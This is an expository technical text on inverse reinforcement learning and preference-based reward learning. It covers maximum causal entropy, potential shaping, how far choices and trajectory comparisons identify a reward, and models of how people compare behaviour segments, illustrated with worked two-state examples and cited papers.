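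Soft values remove the disagreement when transitions are deterministic, as Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove. With γ and τ equal to 1, the soft Bellman equation gives

log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s).

When the log probabilities of the actions are added along a path, the V(s′) of each step cancels the −V(s) of the next. This leaves the total reward minus the soft value of the starting state, so the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. With a discount factor below 1, the terms cancel only if the probability of the action at step t is raised to the power γ^t, and the resulting products no longer form a probability distribution over paths.

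### Splitting one choice into pairs

An analyst with software for pairwise comparisons can split each free choice into pairs, pairing the chosen action as the winner with each alternative. In the split data, one action beats another exactly as often as it won a free choice, so the odds between any two actions are the ratio of their free-choice wins. These odds are right if the Luce rule holds. When each action in a state has its own unconstrained score, fitting the pairs gives exactly the same estimates as fitting the Luce model directly.

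However, the estimates will look more precise than they are. With ten equally popular actions, each choice becomes nine comparisons. Software that treats these comparisons as independent will report standard errors less than half their true size.

Rankings raise a similar issue. To train InstructGPT, a 2022 language model, OpenAI asked people to rank several responses to the same prompt, then split each ranking of K responses into K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Zhu and colleagues compare this with fitting the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of Luce choices, each from the options still left. Both methods converge to the true weights, but the Plackett-Luce fit has lower variance in large samples. Its errors were also smaller in simulations with rankings of four and nine options, especially with nine.

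### When luck looks like preference

Choosing actions and choosing whole paths are no longer equivalent when chance affects the transitions, because an agent can choose an action but not its outcome. The usual trajectory-based formula for this case multiplies in the probabilities of the chance events:

P(path) ∝ (product of transition probabilities) × exp(total reward).

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents a trajectory distribution adjusted for random dynamics in this way. Gleave and Toyer explain the problem using the example of an agent that can take a long, safe route to a goal or try a shortcut, which leads to the goal half the time and to a bad outcome otherwise.

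Suppose γ and τ are 1, the goal is worth 0 and the bad outcome is worth −x. In 100 trips the agent takes the shortcut ten times, reaching the goal in five and the bad outcome in five. If the agent compares soft values, the shortcut is worth −x/2, the average of its two outcomes. The log-odds of taking it are log(10/90) = −2.20, so x is 4.39.

In the path formula, the safe route has weight 1, the lucky shortcut has weight 1/2 and the unlucky shortcut has weight exp(−x)/2. The maximum-likelihood fit is x = 1.85, which matches the observed 5 per cent of bad endings. The fitted model predicts that the agent will try the shortcut 37 times in 100 and succeed in 32 of those 37. It matches the number of bad endings only by giving the shortcut a higher success rate than it has in the environment, and an analyst who trusts the model will conclude that the bad outcome is less than half as bad as it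 really is.

Gleave and Toyer describe the error as letting the agent choose an outcome, with a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of its probability. For a shortcut that succeeds half the time, the penalty for choosing success is log 2, or 0.693, however bad failure would be. If failure had a reward of −100, the formula would still give the shortcut a probability of one third, although its average reward would be −50.

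*Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024) explains that any policy in the real environment produces path probabilities that are products of its action probabilities and the true transition probabilities, but the distribution that maximises entropy over paths may not have this form. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend the path formula by replacing its heuristic derivation with a rigorous one. They prove that, among all distributions with the observed feature averages, it is the closest to the environment's own dynamics in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. But their derivation doesn't require that any policy could produce the distribution, so it doesn't rule out 32 successes in 37 attempts at a fair gamble.

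Causal entropy solves the problem by keeping the transition probabilities fixed and counting only the randomness in the agent's actions. This gives the softmax policy with soft values, which average over an action's possible outcomes. The transition probabilities enter the likelihood as factors that don't depend on the reward. In the shortcut example, the estimate of x depends on the numbers of attempts (ten) and safe trips (ninety), and would be the same if all ten attempts had ended well.

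### Learning a policy from two-option questions

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, start from answers to questions and aim directly for a policy, without estimating a reward on the way. An annotator sees a state s and two actions and picks the better one. Their theorem assumes that the annotator prefers a to b with probability

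σ(β(Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,b))),

where Q* is the soft value of an action when the agent acts optimally with entropy weight λ. The number β measures how consistently the annotator picks the action with the higher value.

The learner adjusts a policy π and predicts the same answer with probability

σ(α(log π(a|s) − log π(b|s))).

Its loss is the average of −log of the probability it gave to the actual answers. The theorem states that if every pair comes up equally often and the policy can take any form that gives each action a positive probability, the loss has a single minimum at

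π(a|s) = exp((β/α) Q*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp((β/α) Q*(s,b)).

When α/β equals λ, this is the optimal policy for the entropy-regularised problem.

The published proof drops some terms when it compares two first-order conditions, but there is a short argument that avoids this step. Let p be the true probability of an answer and q the learner's prediction. The expected loss on that pair is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which has its minimum only at q = p. The learner can reach this minimum for all pairs at once by setting

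log π(a|s) = (β/α) Q*(s,a) + constant,

with the constant chosen to make the probabilities sum to one. Any other policy gets at least one difference in log-probability wrong and so has a higher loss. The argument also shows that the pairs need not come up equally often, as long as the questions connect all the actions in a state.

The ratio β/α is the inverse temperature of the learned policy. Doubling β, the annotator's consistency, doubles all the policy's log-odds. Doubling α halves them, because half the gap in log-probability then accounts for the same answers. The answers determine only the product of β and the differences in Q*, so a developer who doesn't know β can't tell which α will give the intended temperature.

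A wrong ratio changes more than the policy's randomness. In the two-state example, suppose λ and β are 1 but the developer sets α to 2. The learned policy then goes left in A with probability σ(1.127/2) = 0.637, whereas the optimal policy does so with probability 0.755 at temperature 1 and 0.693 at temperature 2. The learned policy matches neither because it chooses at temperature 2 using values that are correct only if it makes its future choices at temperature 1.

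Context offsets cause no problem here because a policy depends only on differences within each state. The learner doesn't need to link the states because the theorem assumes the annotator has already done so by judging each action on everything that follows from it. If the annotator compared only immediate rewards, with α and β equal to 1, the learned policy would go left in A with probability 0.269.

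Khorasani and colleagues also extend the result to comparisons of whole trajectories. That proof replaces the expected value of the next state with the value of the state that actually followed, as if transitions were deterministic, so it doesn't cover cases like the shortcut.

### Options the chooser never considered

The likelihood of a free choice includes every action the analyst believes was available. Suppose three actions have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Half the time, the agent doesn't notice the best one and chooses between the other two, but the analyst assumes it always considers all three.

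| Action | True score | Share when noticing all three | Share when missing the first | Overall share | Inferred score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.665 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.62 |
| Second | 1 | 0.245 | 0.731 | 0.488 | 1.00 |
| Third | 0 | 0.090 | 0.269 | 0.179 | 0 |

The analyst concludes that the second action is better than the first and predicts that the agent would pick the first with probability 0.41 if asked directly to choose between them. The true probability is 0.731, because the question makes the agent consider both. More data of the same kind won't correct the mistake, and the model fits the overall shares exactly because it has a free score for each of the three actions. If the agent never noticed the first action, the analyst would put its score below any finite number.

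Leaving out an option that the agent did consider is less harmful in a single state. If the analyst discards every choice of the first action, the odds between the other two are still correct, by the independence of irrelevant alternatives. But the omission can distort inferences about earlier states. For example, a third action in B with a reward of 1 adds 0.281 to B's soft value. An analyst who knows the other rewards in B but leaves this action out will attribute the extra value to the act of going left in A.

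*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who picks up an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging. A robot wrongly assumes that the shopper could also see a cheaper, larger pack in a dull wrapper, so it concludes that the shopper turned down more peanuts at a lower price. The paper finds that some mistakes about the available options harm reward inference much more than others. In the worst case, the robot takes the person's choice to be the worst one available and revises its estimate strongly towards the opposite of the true reward.

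## What choices leave undetermined about the reward

An analyst who misjudges the agent's options can infer the wrong reward. Even without such mistakes, many different rewards explain the agent's choices perfectly. This is true even if the record of choices is unlimited, the agent follows a softmax policy with soft values, and the analyst knows the agent's options, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the temperature.

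### Potential shaping

In the two-state example, left earns 0 and leads to B, while right earns 1. In B, up earns 2 and down earns 0. Adding 5 to the reward for left and subtracting 5 from both rewards in B gives 5 for left, 1 for right, −3 for up and −5 for down. Up still earns 2 more than down, so the choice probabilities in B stay the same. The soft value of B falls from 2.127 to −2.873, which offsets the extra 5 for going left. Left therefore keeps its soft value of 2.127, and the agent still takes it with probability 0.755.

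This is a case of potential shaping. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, with zero for the end of an episode, and change the reward to

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s).

The example has Φ(B) = 5 and Φ(A) = 0. Kang credits the result that such changes never alter the choices to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002, and gives a short proof. Try Q̃(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s) as the new action values. Lowering every action value in a state by Φ(s) lowers the log-sum by the same amount, so Ṽ(s) = V(s) − Φ(s). Then

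r̃(s,a) + γ E[Ṽ(s′)] = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)] − Φ(s) = Q̃(s,a).

Q̃ therefore satisfies the soft Bellman equation for the new reward. That equation has only one solution, so Q̃ gives the new action values. Within each state, they all differ from the old ones by the same context offset, which cancels in the softmax formula.

The converse also holds, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show for softmax policies. Since τ log π(a|s) equals Q(s,a) − V(s), the reward is

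r(s,a) = τ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)].

The record reveals the first term but not the state values. If two rewards r₁ and r₂ lead to the same policy, subtracting their equations removes the first term and leaves

r₁(s,a) − r₂(s,a) = γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), with Φ = V₂ − V₁.

A softmax policy therefore determines the reward only up to potential shaping. Cao and colleagues also prove that for any state values V, exactly one reward yields both those values and the observed policy, so the ambiguity amounts to one free number for each state.

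Shaping changes the total discounted reward of every path from a given start by the same amount, −Φ(start). In the example, the record therefore shows that going left and then up earns 1 more than going right, which earns 1 more than going left and then down. But the reward for left minus the reward for right could be any number, so the record can't show whether the agent likes going left for its own sake.

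### The logarithm of the policy as a reward

Setting every state value to zero in the formula for r gives the reward τ log π(a|s). In the example this is −0.281 for left, −1.408 for right, −0.127 for up and −2.127 for down. The soft value of B is then log(0.881 + 0.119) = log 1 = 0, and the soft value of A is zero for the same reason. Because every state has zero value under these rewards, the reward for each action has to include whatever makes the next state attractive. This log-policy reward is the soft advantage, and shaping the true reward with Φ = V produces it.

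Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that the log-policy reward correctly measures how much better one policy is than another, provided the transitions and the discount factor stay the same. Under the true reward, always going left and then up earns 2, and always going right earns 1. Under the log-policy reward, they earn −0.408 and −1.408, so the difference is still 1.

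The log-policy reward also predicts how the agent will replan if it loses an option. Suppose up disappears from B. Under the true reward, left is now worth 0 and right 1, so the agent goes left with probability 0.269. Under the log-policy reward, left is worth −0.281 − 2.127 = −2.408 and right −1.408, so the probability of going left is again 0.269. A program that copied the agent's old choices in A would keep choosing left with probability 0.755.

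For these purposes an analyst can estimate the choice probabilities, take logarithms and stop. But Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning, when it searches among log-policy rewards, solves the same problem as fitting the policy directly by maximum likelihood, even on a finite dataset. The reward that such an algorithm outputs may therefore only describe the behaviour.

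### When the environment changes

Rewards that fit the choices in one environment equally well can predict different choices in another. The table gives the probability of going left in A under each of three such rewards. In the last row, the two actions in A swap destinations, so right leads to B and left ends the episode.

| Change | True reward | Log-policy reward | Reward shaped with Φ(B) = 5 |
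|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.755 | 0.755 | 0.755 |
| Up removed from B | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| Discount factor of 0.5 | 0.516 | 0.755 | 0.928 |
| Destinations swapped | 0.042 | 0.755 | 0.999 |

After the swap, going right earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state with value 2.127, so the agent should nearly always go right. The log-policy reward for going left still includes the value of reaching B, even though going left no longer leads there.

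Whether the prediction is correct depends on what the agent gets the extra reward for. If it received the 5 for arriving in B, by whatever route, then after the swap it would receive the 5 for going right, and the prediction would be correct. Potential shaping in this form preserves the best policies under any transitions, as Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999. But a reward of the form r(s,a) is given for the action, whatever state it leads to. In the original environment left always leads to B, so we can't tell from the record whether the agent was rewarded for going left or for arriving in B.

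Random transitions add to the ambiguity. If an action leads to C or D with equal probability, a reward of 10 for reaching C and 0 for reaching D gives the action the same expected reward as 0 for C and 10 for D, so choices in that environment can't distinguish the two reward functions. In an environment where the action always leads to C, its expected reward is 10 under the first function and 0 under the second. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version for rewards that may depend on the outcome. For any set of expected rewards assigned to the actions whose transition probabilities have changed, some reward function fits the old choices perfectly and produces exactly those expected rewards in the new environment.

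### Picking one reward from the set

The anchor actions of the previous section are one remedy. With a₀ as the anchor in each state, the formula for r rearranges to

V(s) = r(s,a₀) − τ log π(a₀|s) + γ E[V(s′) after a₀].

For γ < 1 this has a single solution, by the same argument as for the soft Bellman equation, and that solution determines the other rewards. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it rules out no pattern of choices. An analyst who wrongly believes that down earns 1 will therefore conclude that up earns 3 and left earns −1, with no sign of error in the choices.

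Anchors also work poorly when people almost never take the anchor action, because the analyst then has to estimate the logarithm of a tiny probability, and any error affects every reward in that state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) therefore allows a wider class of conditions, which fix a weighted average of the rewards in each state, for instance by making them sum to zero. If a separate dataset records how well people fared on average in each state under the same behaviour, the analyst can instead set the average reward to the recorded outcome. This choice is better founded because it adds information about the reward.

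Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, use least squares to choose among the rewards that fit the policy. They take the one with the smallest average square, weighting each state and action by how often it occurs. Exactly one such reward always exists, and converting the estimated policy into a reward doesn't amplify its errors much. They state that this selects one representative and doesn't remove the ambiguity.

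The next table applies these rules to the two-state example, with the least-squares weights equal to how often the agent takes each action per episode.

| Rule | Left | Right | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct anchors (true reward) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Log-policy reward | −0.28 | −1.41 | −0.13 | −2.13 |
| Rewards sum to zero in each state | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Least squares | 0.15 | −0.46 | 0.39 | −1.61 |

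All four rows produce identical choices, even though right has the higher immediate reward in the first row, left has the higher one in the second and fourth, and the two are equal in the third. Someone who takes the least-squares reward to show what the agent enjoys would get the comparison in A backwards.

### Restricting the form of the reward

An analyst can also assume that the reward depends only on the state. This excludes most shaped rewards, since shaping usually adds different amounts to different actions. According to Kang, choices determine a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when only constant potentials add the same amount to every action in each state, so the actions must differ enough in where they lead.

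This can fail for a watchman whose shifts alternate between day and night whatever he does, and who chooses only where to stand. Adding 1 to the reward of every daytime state and subtracting 1/γ from that of every night-time state doesn't affect his choices, because the changes cancel over each day and the following night once the night's reward is discounted by γ. Cao and colleagues use such a cycle in one of their proofs.

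Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a 2017 method, assumes that the reward depends only on the state. It trains a classifier to tell the agent's behaviour from a learner's and tries to split the resulting score into a reward and a potential. Kang finds that this split reliably removes the shaping ambiguity only if transitions are also deterministic, the states are suitably connected and covered by the data, and training reaches its exact equilibrium.

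The assumption that reward depends only on the state may also be false. In B, up and down both end the episode, so an agent with a state-only reward would choose them equally often. The agent chose up 88 per cent of the time, which rules out such a reward. In other cases the assumption could be wrong without the choices showing it.

A milder assumption is that rewards stay the same over time, which lets the analyst learn about them from choices made before a deadline. If the agent in A knows that this is its last decision, only the immediate rewards matter and it goes left with probability 0.269, so the analyst can infer that left earns 1 less than right. Cao and colleagues prove that choices at different distances from a known deadline determine the reward up to a constant, if the analyst knows what the agent receives at the end and the available actions lead to a sufficiently varied mix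 of states.

### Watching the same chooser under other conditions

A change in the discount factor can do the same work as a deadline. Suppose that the analyst sees the agent in the two-state example once with γ = 1 and once with γ = 0.5. The log-odds of left against right are 1.127 and 0.0635. They equal

r(left) − r(right) + γ V(B),

and V(B) is the same both times because nothing follows the choice there. Subtracting gives 0.5 × V(B) = 1.0635, so V(B) is 2.127 and left earns 1 less than right. With V(B) known, the choices in B show that up earns 2 and down 0. Only the overall level of the rewards in A stays open, because the agent never comes back to A.

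Cao and colleagues prove the general result for two environments with different transitions, different discount factors or both. Each environment gives an expression for the same reward in terms of its own unknown state values. Setting the two expressions equal gives one linear equation for each state and action, with two unknowns for each state, its value in each environment. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues, in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), also study two experts who share a reward but act in different environments. They cover three environments and the case where only the discount factor differs as well.

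Environments that differ only slightly are of little practical use. With discount factors of 1 and 0.95, the analyst in the example would have to divide by 0.05 instead of 0.5, which would multiply any error in the log-odds by 20. The method also assumes that the analyst knows both discount factors and that the chooser's reward is the same in both environments, and neither assumption is certain to hold for people.

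If the analyst can choose the environments, some will reveal much more about the reward than others. The algorithm in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) first shows the expert each available environment in turn, then picks the one expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. If the temperature is known and the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the worst loss from using the inferred reward in any available environment falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, however many environments there are.

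They tested this with simulated softmax experts in random decision problems with 20 states and five actions. After 100 demonstrations from an uneven mix of ten environments, they measured the worst loss over 1,000 new ones:

| Method | Worst loss in new environments |
|---|---|
| Choosing environments actively from the start | 0.126 |
| Cycling first, then choosing actively | 0.136 |
| Cycling throughout | 0.196 |
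| Copying the policy from one environment | 0.200 |
| Inferring a reward from one environment | 0.244 |

The bottom two rows support the theory on the previous pages. A reward inferred from a single environment did worse in new environments than a plain copy of the expert's policy. Actively choosing environments helped because some were more informative than others. When all ten differed to a similar degree, cycling through them did almost as well (0.032 against 0.029).

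In a second test, with 100 random mazes, active choice from the start did as well after 20 demonstrations as cycling did after 100. The algorithm often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that it values all the ordinary squares equally.

### Reward scale and temperature

Even observing choices in many environments does not determine the scale of the reward. Doubling all rewards and the temperature τ leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, whatever the transitions and discount factor, just as it does in a single decision. Van der Laan and colleagues follow the usual practice of setting τ to 1 and reporting rewards in those units.

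This is harmless until someone combines the inferred rewards with a quantity that has its own units. If the true temperature is 1 and a company adds a bonus of 1 for going right, the agent goes left with probability 0.532. An analyst who had assumed τ = 2, and so inferred doubled rewards, would predict 0.652, because the bonus is half as large relative to those rewards.

Comparisons between people have the same problem. If one person's log-odds are twice another's, that person may care twice as much or may simply choose more consistently. Knowing the rewards of two actions in one state would resolve this by determining the temperature. For example, if the analyst knows that up pays 2 euros more than down, and the log-odds of choosing up over down are 2, the temperature is 1 euro.

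### Preferences and departures from rationality

The scale can also change sign. With rewards of 0 for left, −1 for right, −2 for up and 0 for down, and a temperature of −1, every action value changes sign, and dividing by the temperature changes it back. The agent still goes left with probability 0.755. This agent wants the opposite of what the original wants and tends to pick what is worse for it. The two behave identically in every environment, so observing them in more environments cannot distinguish them.

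Armstrong and Mindermann prove a much broader result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). In their model, a planner turns a reward into actions. Unless something is known about the planner, behaviour can't determine which reward and planner produced it. The same behaviour fits a perfectly rational planner with a reward for doing whatever the agent does, a perfectly anti-rational planner with the opposite reward, or a planner that follows fixed habits and has no preferences. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because these pairs are also very simple to describe.

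Some departures from rationality are easier to detect. In the two-state example, an agent that never thinks ahead and has the log-policy reward makes the same choices as a far-sighted agent with the true reward. But when the action up is removed from state B, the short-sighted agent still goes left with probability 0.755, while the far-sighted agent's probability of going left drops to 0.269. A good fit in a single environment is no evidence of foresight, since, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes, any policy that gives every action a positive probability is the softmax policy of some reward. If the chooser doesn't plan as the model assumes, the fitted reward may not be the chooser's own.

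An analyst can narrow down the reward by adding assumptions to the observed behaviour. One is that people do better than chance at getting what they want, which excludes the negative temperature. Another option is to watch people at tasks whose goal is known, learn what mistakes they make, and allow for those mistakes elsewhere. Armstrong and Mindermann don't deny that these approaches can help, but they argue that the assumptions have to come from outside the observed behaviour. The assumptions may also carry over poorly from one task to another, since a careful chess player may be bad at saving for a pension.

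### What trajectory comparisons add

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is used for. Skalse and colleagues say that a use tolerates the ambiguity of a data source if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result for that use. They apply this test to observed choices and to comparisons in which someone chooses between two trajectories based on their total rewards, with Bradley-Terry noise of known temperature.

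Comparisons between whole trajectories can detect potential shaping only when the trajectories start in states with different potentials, because shaping changes each trajectory's total reward by −Φ(start). Comparisons can also reveal the difference in reward between a trajectory through C and one through D, whereas choices between actions reveal only the average reward of an action that could lead to either.

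Perfectly consistent comparisons carry less information than noisy ones, because they show only the order. For example, they can't distinguish three trajectories with total rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0 from three with total rewards of 2, 0.5 and 0. An even gamble between the best and worst trajectories is worth 1 in both cases, which is less than the middle trajectory in the first case and more in the second. With Bradley-Terry noise, the frequency of each answer also reveals the size of the difference in total reward between the two trajectories compared.

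The following table applies their theorems to several uses, assuming unlimited data.

| Use of the inferred reward | Softmax choices | Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy in the same environment | Safe | Safe | Unsafe if outcomes are random |
| Softmax policy in the same environment, at a known temperature | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
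| Policy when familiar outcomes get new probabilities, with the same discount factor | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Immediate reward of each action | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

The advantage of noisy comparisons depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form. Skalse and colleagues point out that many other kinds of noise would not reveal the sizes of differences in reward, and that real people rarely match the model perfectly.

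Comparisons of short fragments reveal the most about the reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that if people can compare fragments of any length, including single steps and an empty fragment with zero reward, their answers determine the reward of every possible step exactly. For example, someone comparing going up in B with going left in A would choose up with probability 0.881 under the true reward, but about 0.0003 under the reward shaped with Φ(B) = 5. The result holds only if people add up the rewards inside each fragment and ignore where it ends.

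## What a comparison of two stretches of behaviour measures

To apply the Bradley-Terry model to segments, which are short stretches of states and actions, an analyst has to decide how people score a whole segment. Analysts who decide differently will infer different rewards from the same answers. Most machine-learning work assumes, as Skalse and colleagues do, that people judge a segment only by the rewards inside it. But someone watching a robot or a game can often guess what will happen next, and the guess may affect their answer.

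### Three scores for a segment

Take a segment that starts in state s_0, contains the actions a_0 to a_{T−1} and ends in state s_T. The simplest score is its partial return, the sum of the rewards inside it:

Σ_t r(s_t, a_t).

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this score to train simulated robots and players of Atari video games. People watched pairs of clips, one or two seconds long and usually starting in different states. They could pick one, call the two equally good or say they couldn't compare them. The formula has no discount factor, so using it means assuming that people don't care when in a clip something good happens. Because people make mistakes even when one clip is much better, the researchers also assumed a 10 per cent chance of a random answer, which keeps every probability between 0.05 and 0.95.

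Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, object that partial return ignores the values of the states where a segment starts and ends. In a maze where every step costs 1, two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a partial return of −2. Their alternative is the regret model, in which people prefer the segment whose actions fall less short of optimal ones. The score is the sum of the advantages:

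Σ_t A*(s_t, a_t) = −Σ_t [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)].

The stars mark the ordinary values of an agent that acts optimally from then on. In the maze, the steps towards the goal have a total regret of 0. The steps away have a total regret of 4, because each one wastes a step and takes another to undo. The model assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour and that they judge decisions rather than luck, so buying a lottery ticket remains a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

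Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose the bootstrapped return,

Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T),

where V(s_T) is whatever the person expects to follow, rightly or wrongly.

The three scores are closely related when transitions are deterministic and γ is 1. Each advantage is then r(s_t, a_t) + V*(s_{t+1}) − V*(s_t), and most of the values cancel in the sum, leaving

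Σ_t A*(s_t, a_t) = Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) + V*(s_T) − V*(s_0).

Bootstrapped return adds the value of the final state to the partial return, and the regret model also subtracts the value of the starting state. The table applies the scores to single steps in the two-state example. In that example, left gives a reward of 0 and leads to B, right gives 1, up gives 2 and down gives 0. The regret model appears twice, once with ordinary values and once with soft values.

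| Probability of preferring | Partial return | Regret, ordinary values | Regret, soft values | Bootstrapped return, soft values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right, both in A | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.755 | 0.755 |
| Up to down, both in B | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Left in A to up in B | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.462 | 0.532 |

All the scores agree on up and down because both steps start in the same state and end the episode. For left and right, partial return gives the opposite preference from the other scores because it leaves out the value of reaching B. In the last row, regret and bootstrapped return differ because the steps start in states with different soft values.

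Bootstrapped return and regret can rank two segments differently when their starting states differ. Suppose one chess player blunders from a won position into a drawn one, while another plays the best moves in a lost position and is still losing. If a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the bootstrapped returns are 0 and −1, so the first segment ranks higher by return. The regrets are 1 and 0, so the second ranks higher under the regret model. A person who is asked which segment is better could reasonably judge by either measure.

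Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's answers better than partial return did. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) leaves bootstrapped return to future work.

### What unlimited answers determine

Knox and colleagues also ask which score would be most informative if people used it. They imagine unlimited answers about every pair of segments of some fixed length. They prove that if people compare regret, any reward and discount factor that fit the answers perfectly have the same optimal policies as the true ones. A segment made up of optimal actions has a regret of 0, and every other segment has a positive regret. The segments that rank highest are therefore the optimal ones, and they show which actions are best in each state. The result holds whether or not the answers are noisy.

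Partial return offers no such guarantee. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is better because it earns 0.5 on average. If the win is only 9, the gamble earns −0.5 on average and the safe action is better. Noiseless comparisons of partial returns show only the order of the outcomes, which is the same in both cases. With Bradley-Terry noise, the analyst could in principle distinguish the two cases, but only by detecting that the person prefers the safe outcome to a win once in about 60,000 comparisons rather than once in about 8,000.

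Someone who compares regret prefers the gamble when the win is 11 and the safe action when it is 9, so the answers are informative. But this is an unusual way to judge, because when the win is 11, the person must prefer a clip in which the gamble loses 10 to one in which the safe action loses nothing.

Noiseless partial-return answers can also fail when nothing is random. Suppose a direct exit takes one step with a reward of −2, and a detour takes two steps. The detour is better if each of its steps has a reward of −0.5, but worse if each has a reward of −1.5. People who compare single steps prefer a detour step to the direct exit in both cases, so their answers don't show which route is better.

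When episodes vary in length, comparisons of equally long segments may not determine which policy is best, even if the answers are noisy. Adding a constant to every reward changes both segments' partial returns by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the answers, but it can change the best policy. Subtracting 2 from every reward in the two-state example gives −2 for left, −1 for right, 0 for up and −2 for down. Going left and then up now earns −2, while going right takes only one step and earns −1, so the best first action changes from left to right. Skalse and colleagues' result avoids this problem by including comparisons with an empty fragment, which fix the zero of the reward scale.

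Comparing one-step segments by partial return also gives no information about the discount factor, because the partial return of a single step is just its immediate reward. An optimal agent goes left in A if γ is above 0.5 and right if it is below, but someone comparing partial returns chooses left with probability 0.269 whatever γ is. If they compare regret instead, that probability is 0.731 at γ = 1 and 0.378 at γ = 0.25.

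The theorem for regret is about optimal policies. The reward remains ambiguous because potential shaping leaves every advantage unchanged. For example, shaping with Φ(B) = 5 reverses the preference between up in B and left in A for someone who compares rewards, but someone who compares regret computed from ordinary values is indifferent both before and after. Preferences based on regret therefore leave the same ambiguity in the reward as observed choices do.

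### Beliefs about what comes next

Regret answers can identify the optimal policies only because the person already knows what is optimal. Marklund and Van Roy point out that developers often want AI systems for tasks where people don't know this. In their example, a robot moves in a grid with a treasure. One segment moves left at a cost of 1, and the other heads towards the treasure at a cost of 2. A person who wrongly believes that the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right may prefer the first segment. If the learner's model of the grid correctly has no wraparound, and the learner assumes that the person knows this too, it infers that there is a large reward on the left.

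A learner that assumes bootstrapped return can instead attribute the preference to a high V on the left, which keeps the mistake out of the reward. Comparing single steps may not be enough for this. Suppose someone wrongly expects a further prize in B and so values B at 10. This person strongly prefers left to right in A, which could mean that left earns 10 or that the person values B at 10. Comparing "left, then up" with "up" alone distinguishes the two explanations. Both segments finish at the end of the episode, so their scores differ only by the reward for left. The person chooses each half the time, which shows that left earns 0.

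Marklund and Van Roy's general result, the alignment theorem, rests on two axioms:

- A reward function expresses the person's preferences between lotteries over infinite trajectories. The person prefers the lottery with the higher expected total reward as the discount factor approaches 1.
- The person prefers one segment to another exactly when they would prefer the whole future that they imagine following it. The same imagined policy and transition probabilities must continue every segment, and where the continuation starts must have no lasting effect on how often each state occurs.

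The theorem states that bootstrapped returns computed from some pair of functions r and V then reproduce all the person's preferences between segments. In any such pair, r also ranks the lotteries as the person would. The future the person imagines doesn't have to be realistic, so people with the same goal but different beliefs lead the learner to equivalent rewards.

The theorem doesn't require noisy answers, because a long segment can serve the same purpose as a lottery. If a person could repeat the gamble from the same state, a segment with one win and one loss would total 1 if the win is 11 and −1 if it is 9. Comparing that segment with two safe actions would show whether the win is 11 or 9.

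The conditions exclude some ordinary beliefs. Someone who thinks that an early mistake could permanently shut the robot out of part of the world violates the second axiom. Someone who compares partial returns and ignores the future also violates it in some environments, although Marklund and Van Roy repair this case by adding a fictitious state to the model. They also assume that rewards depend on states the person can see, and that watching a segment doesn't change the person's beliefs, though a clip of the robot passing through a wall presumably would. Finally, the theorem concerns unlimited comparisons. In a simulation with a five-by-five grid and segments of three states, the learner needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when the simulated person's values were larger, and faster when both segments ended in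 the same state, because the values then cancel.

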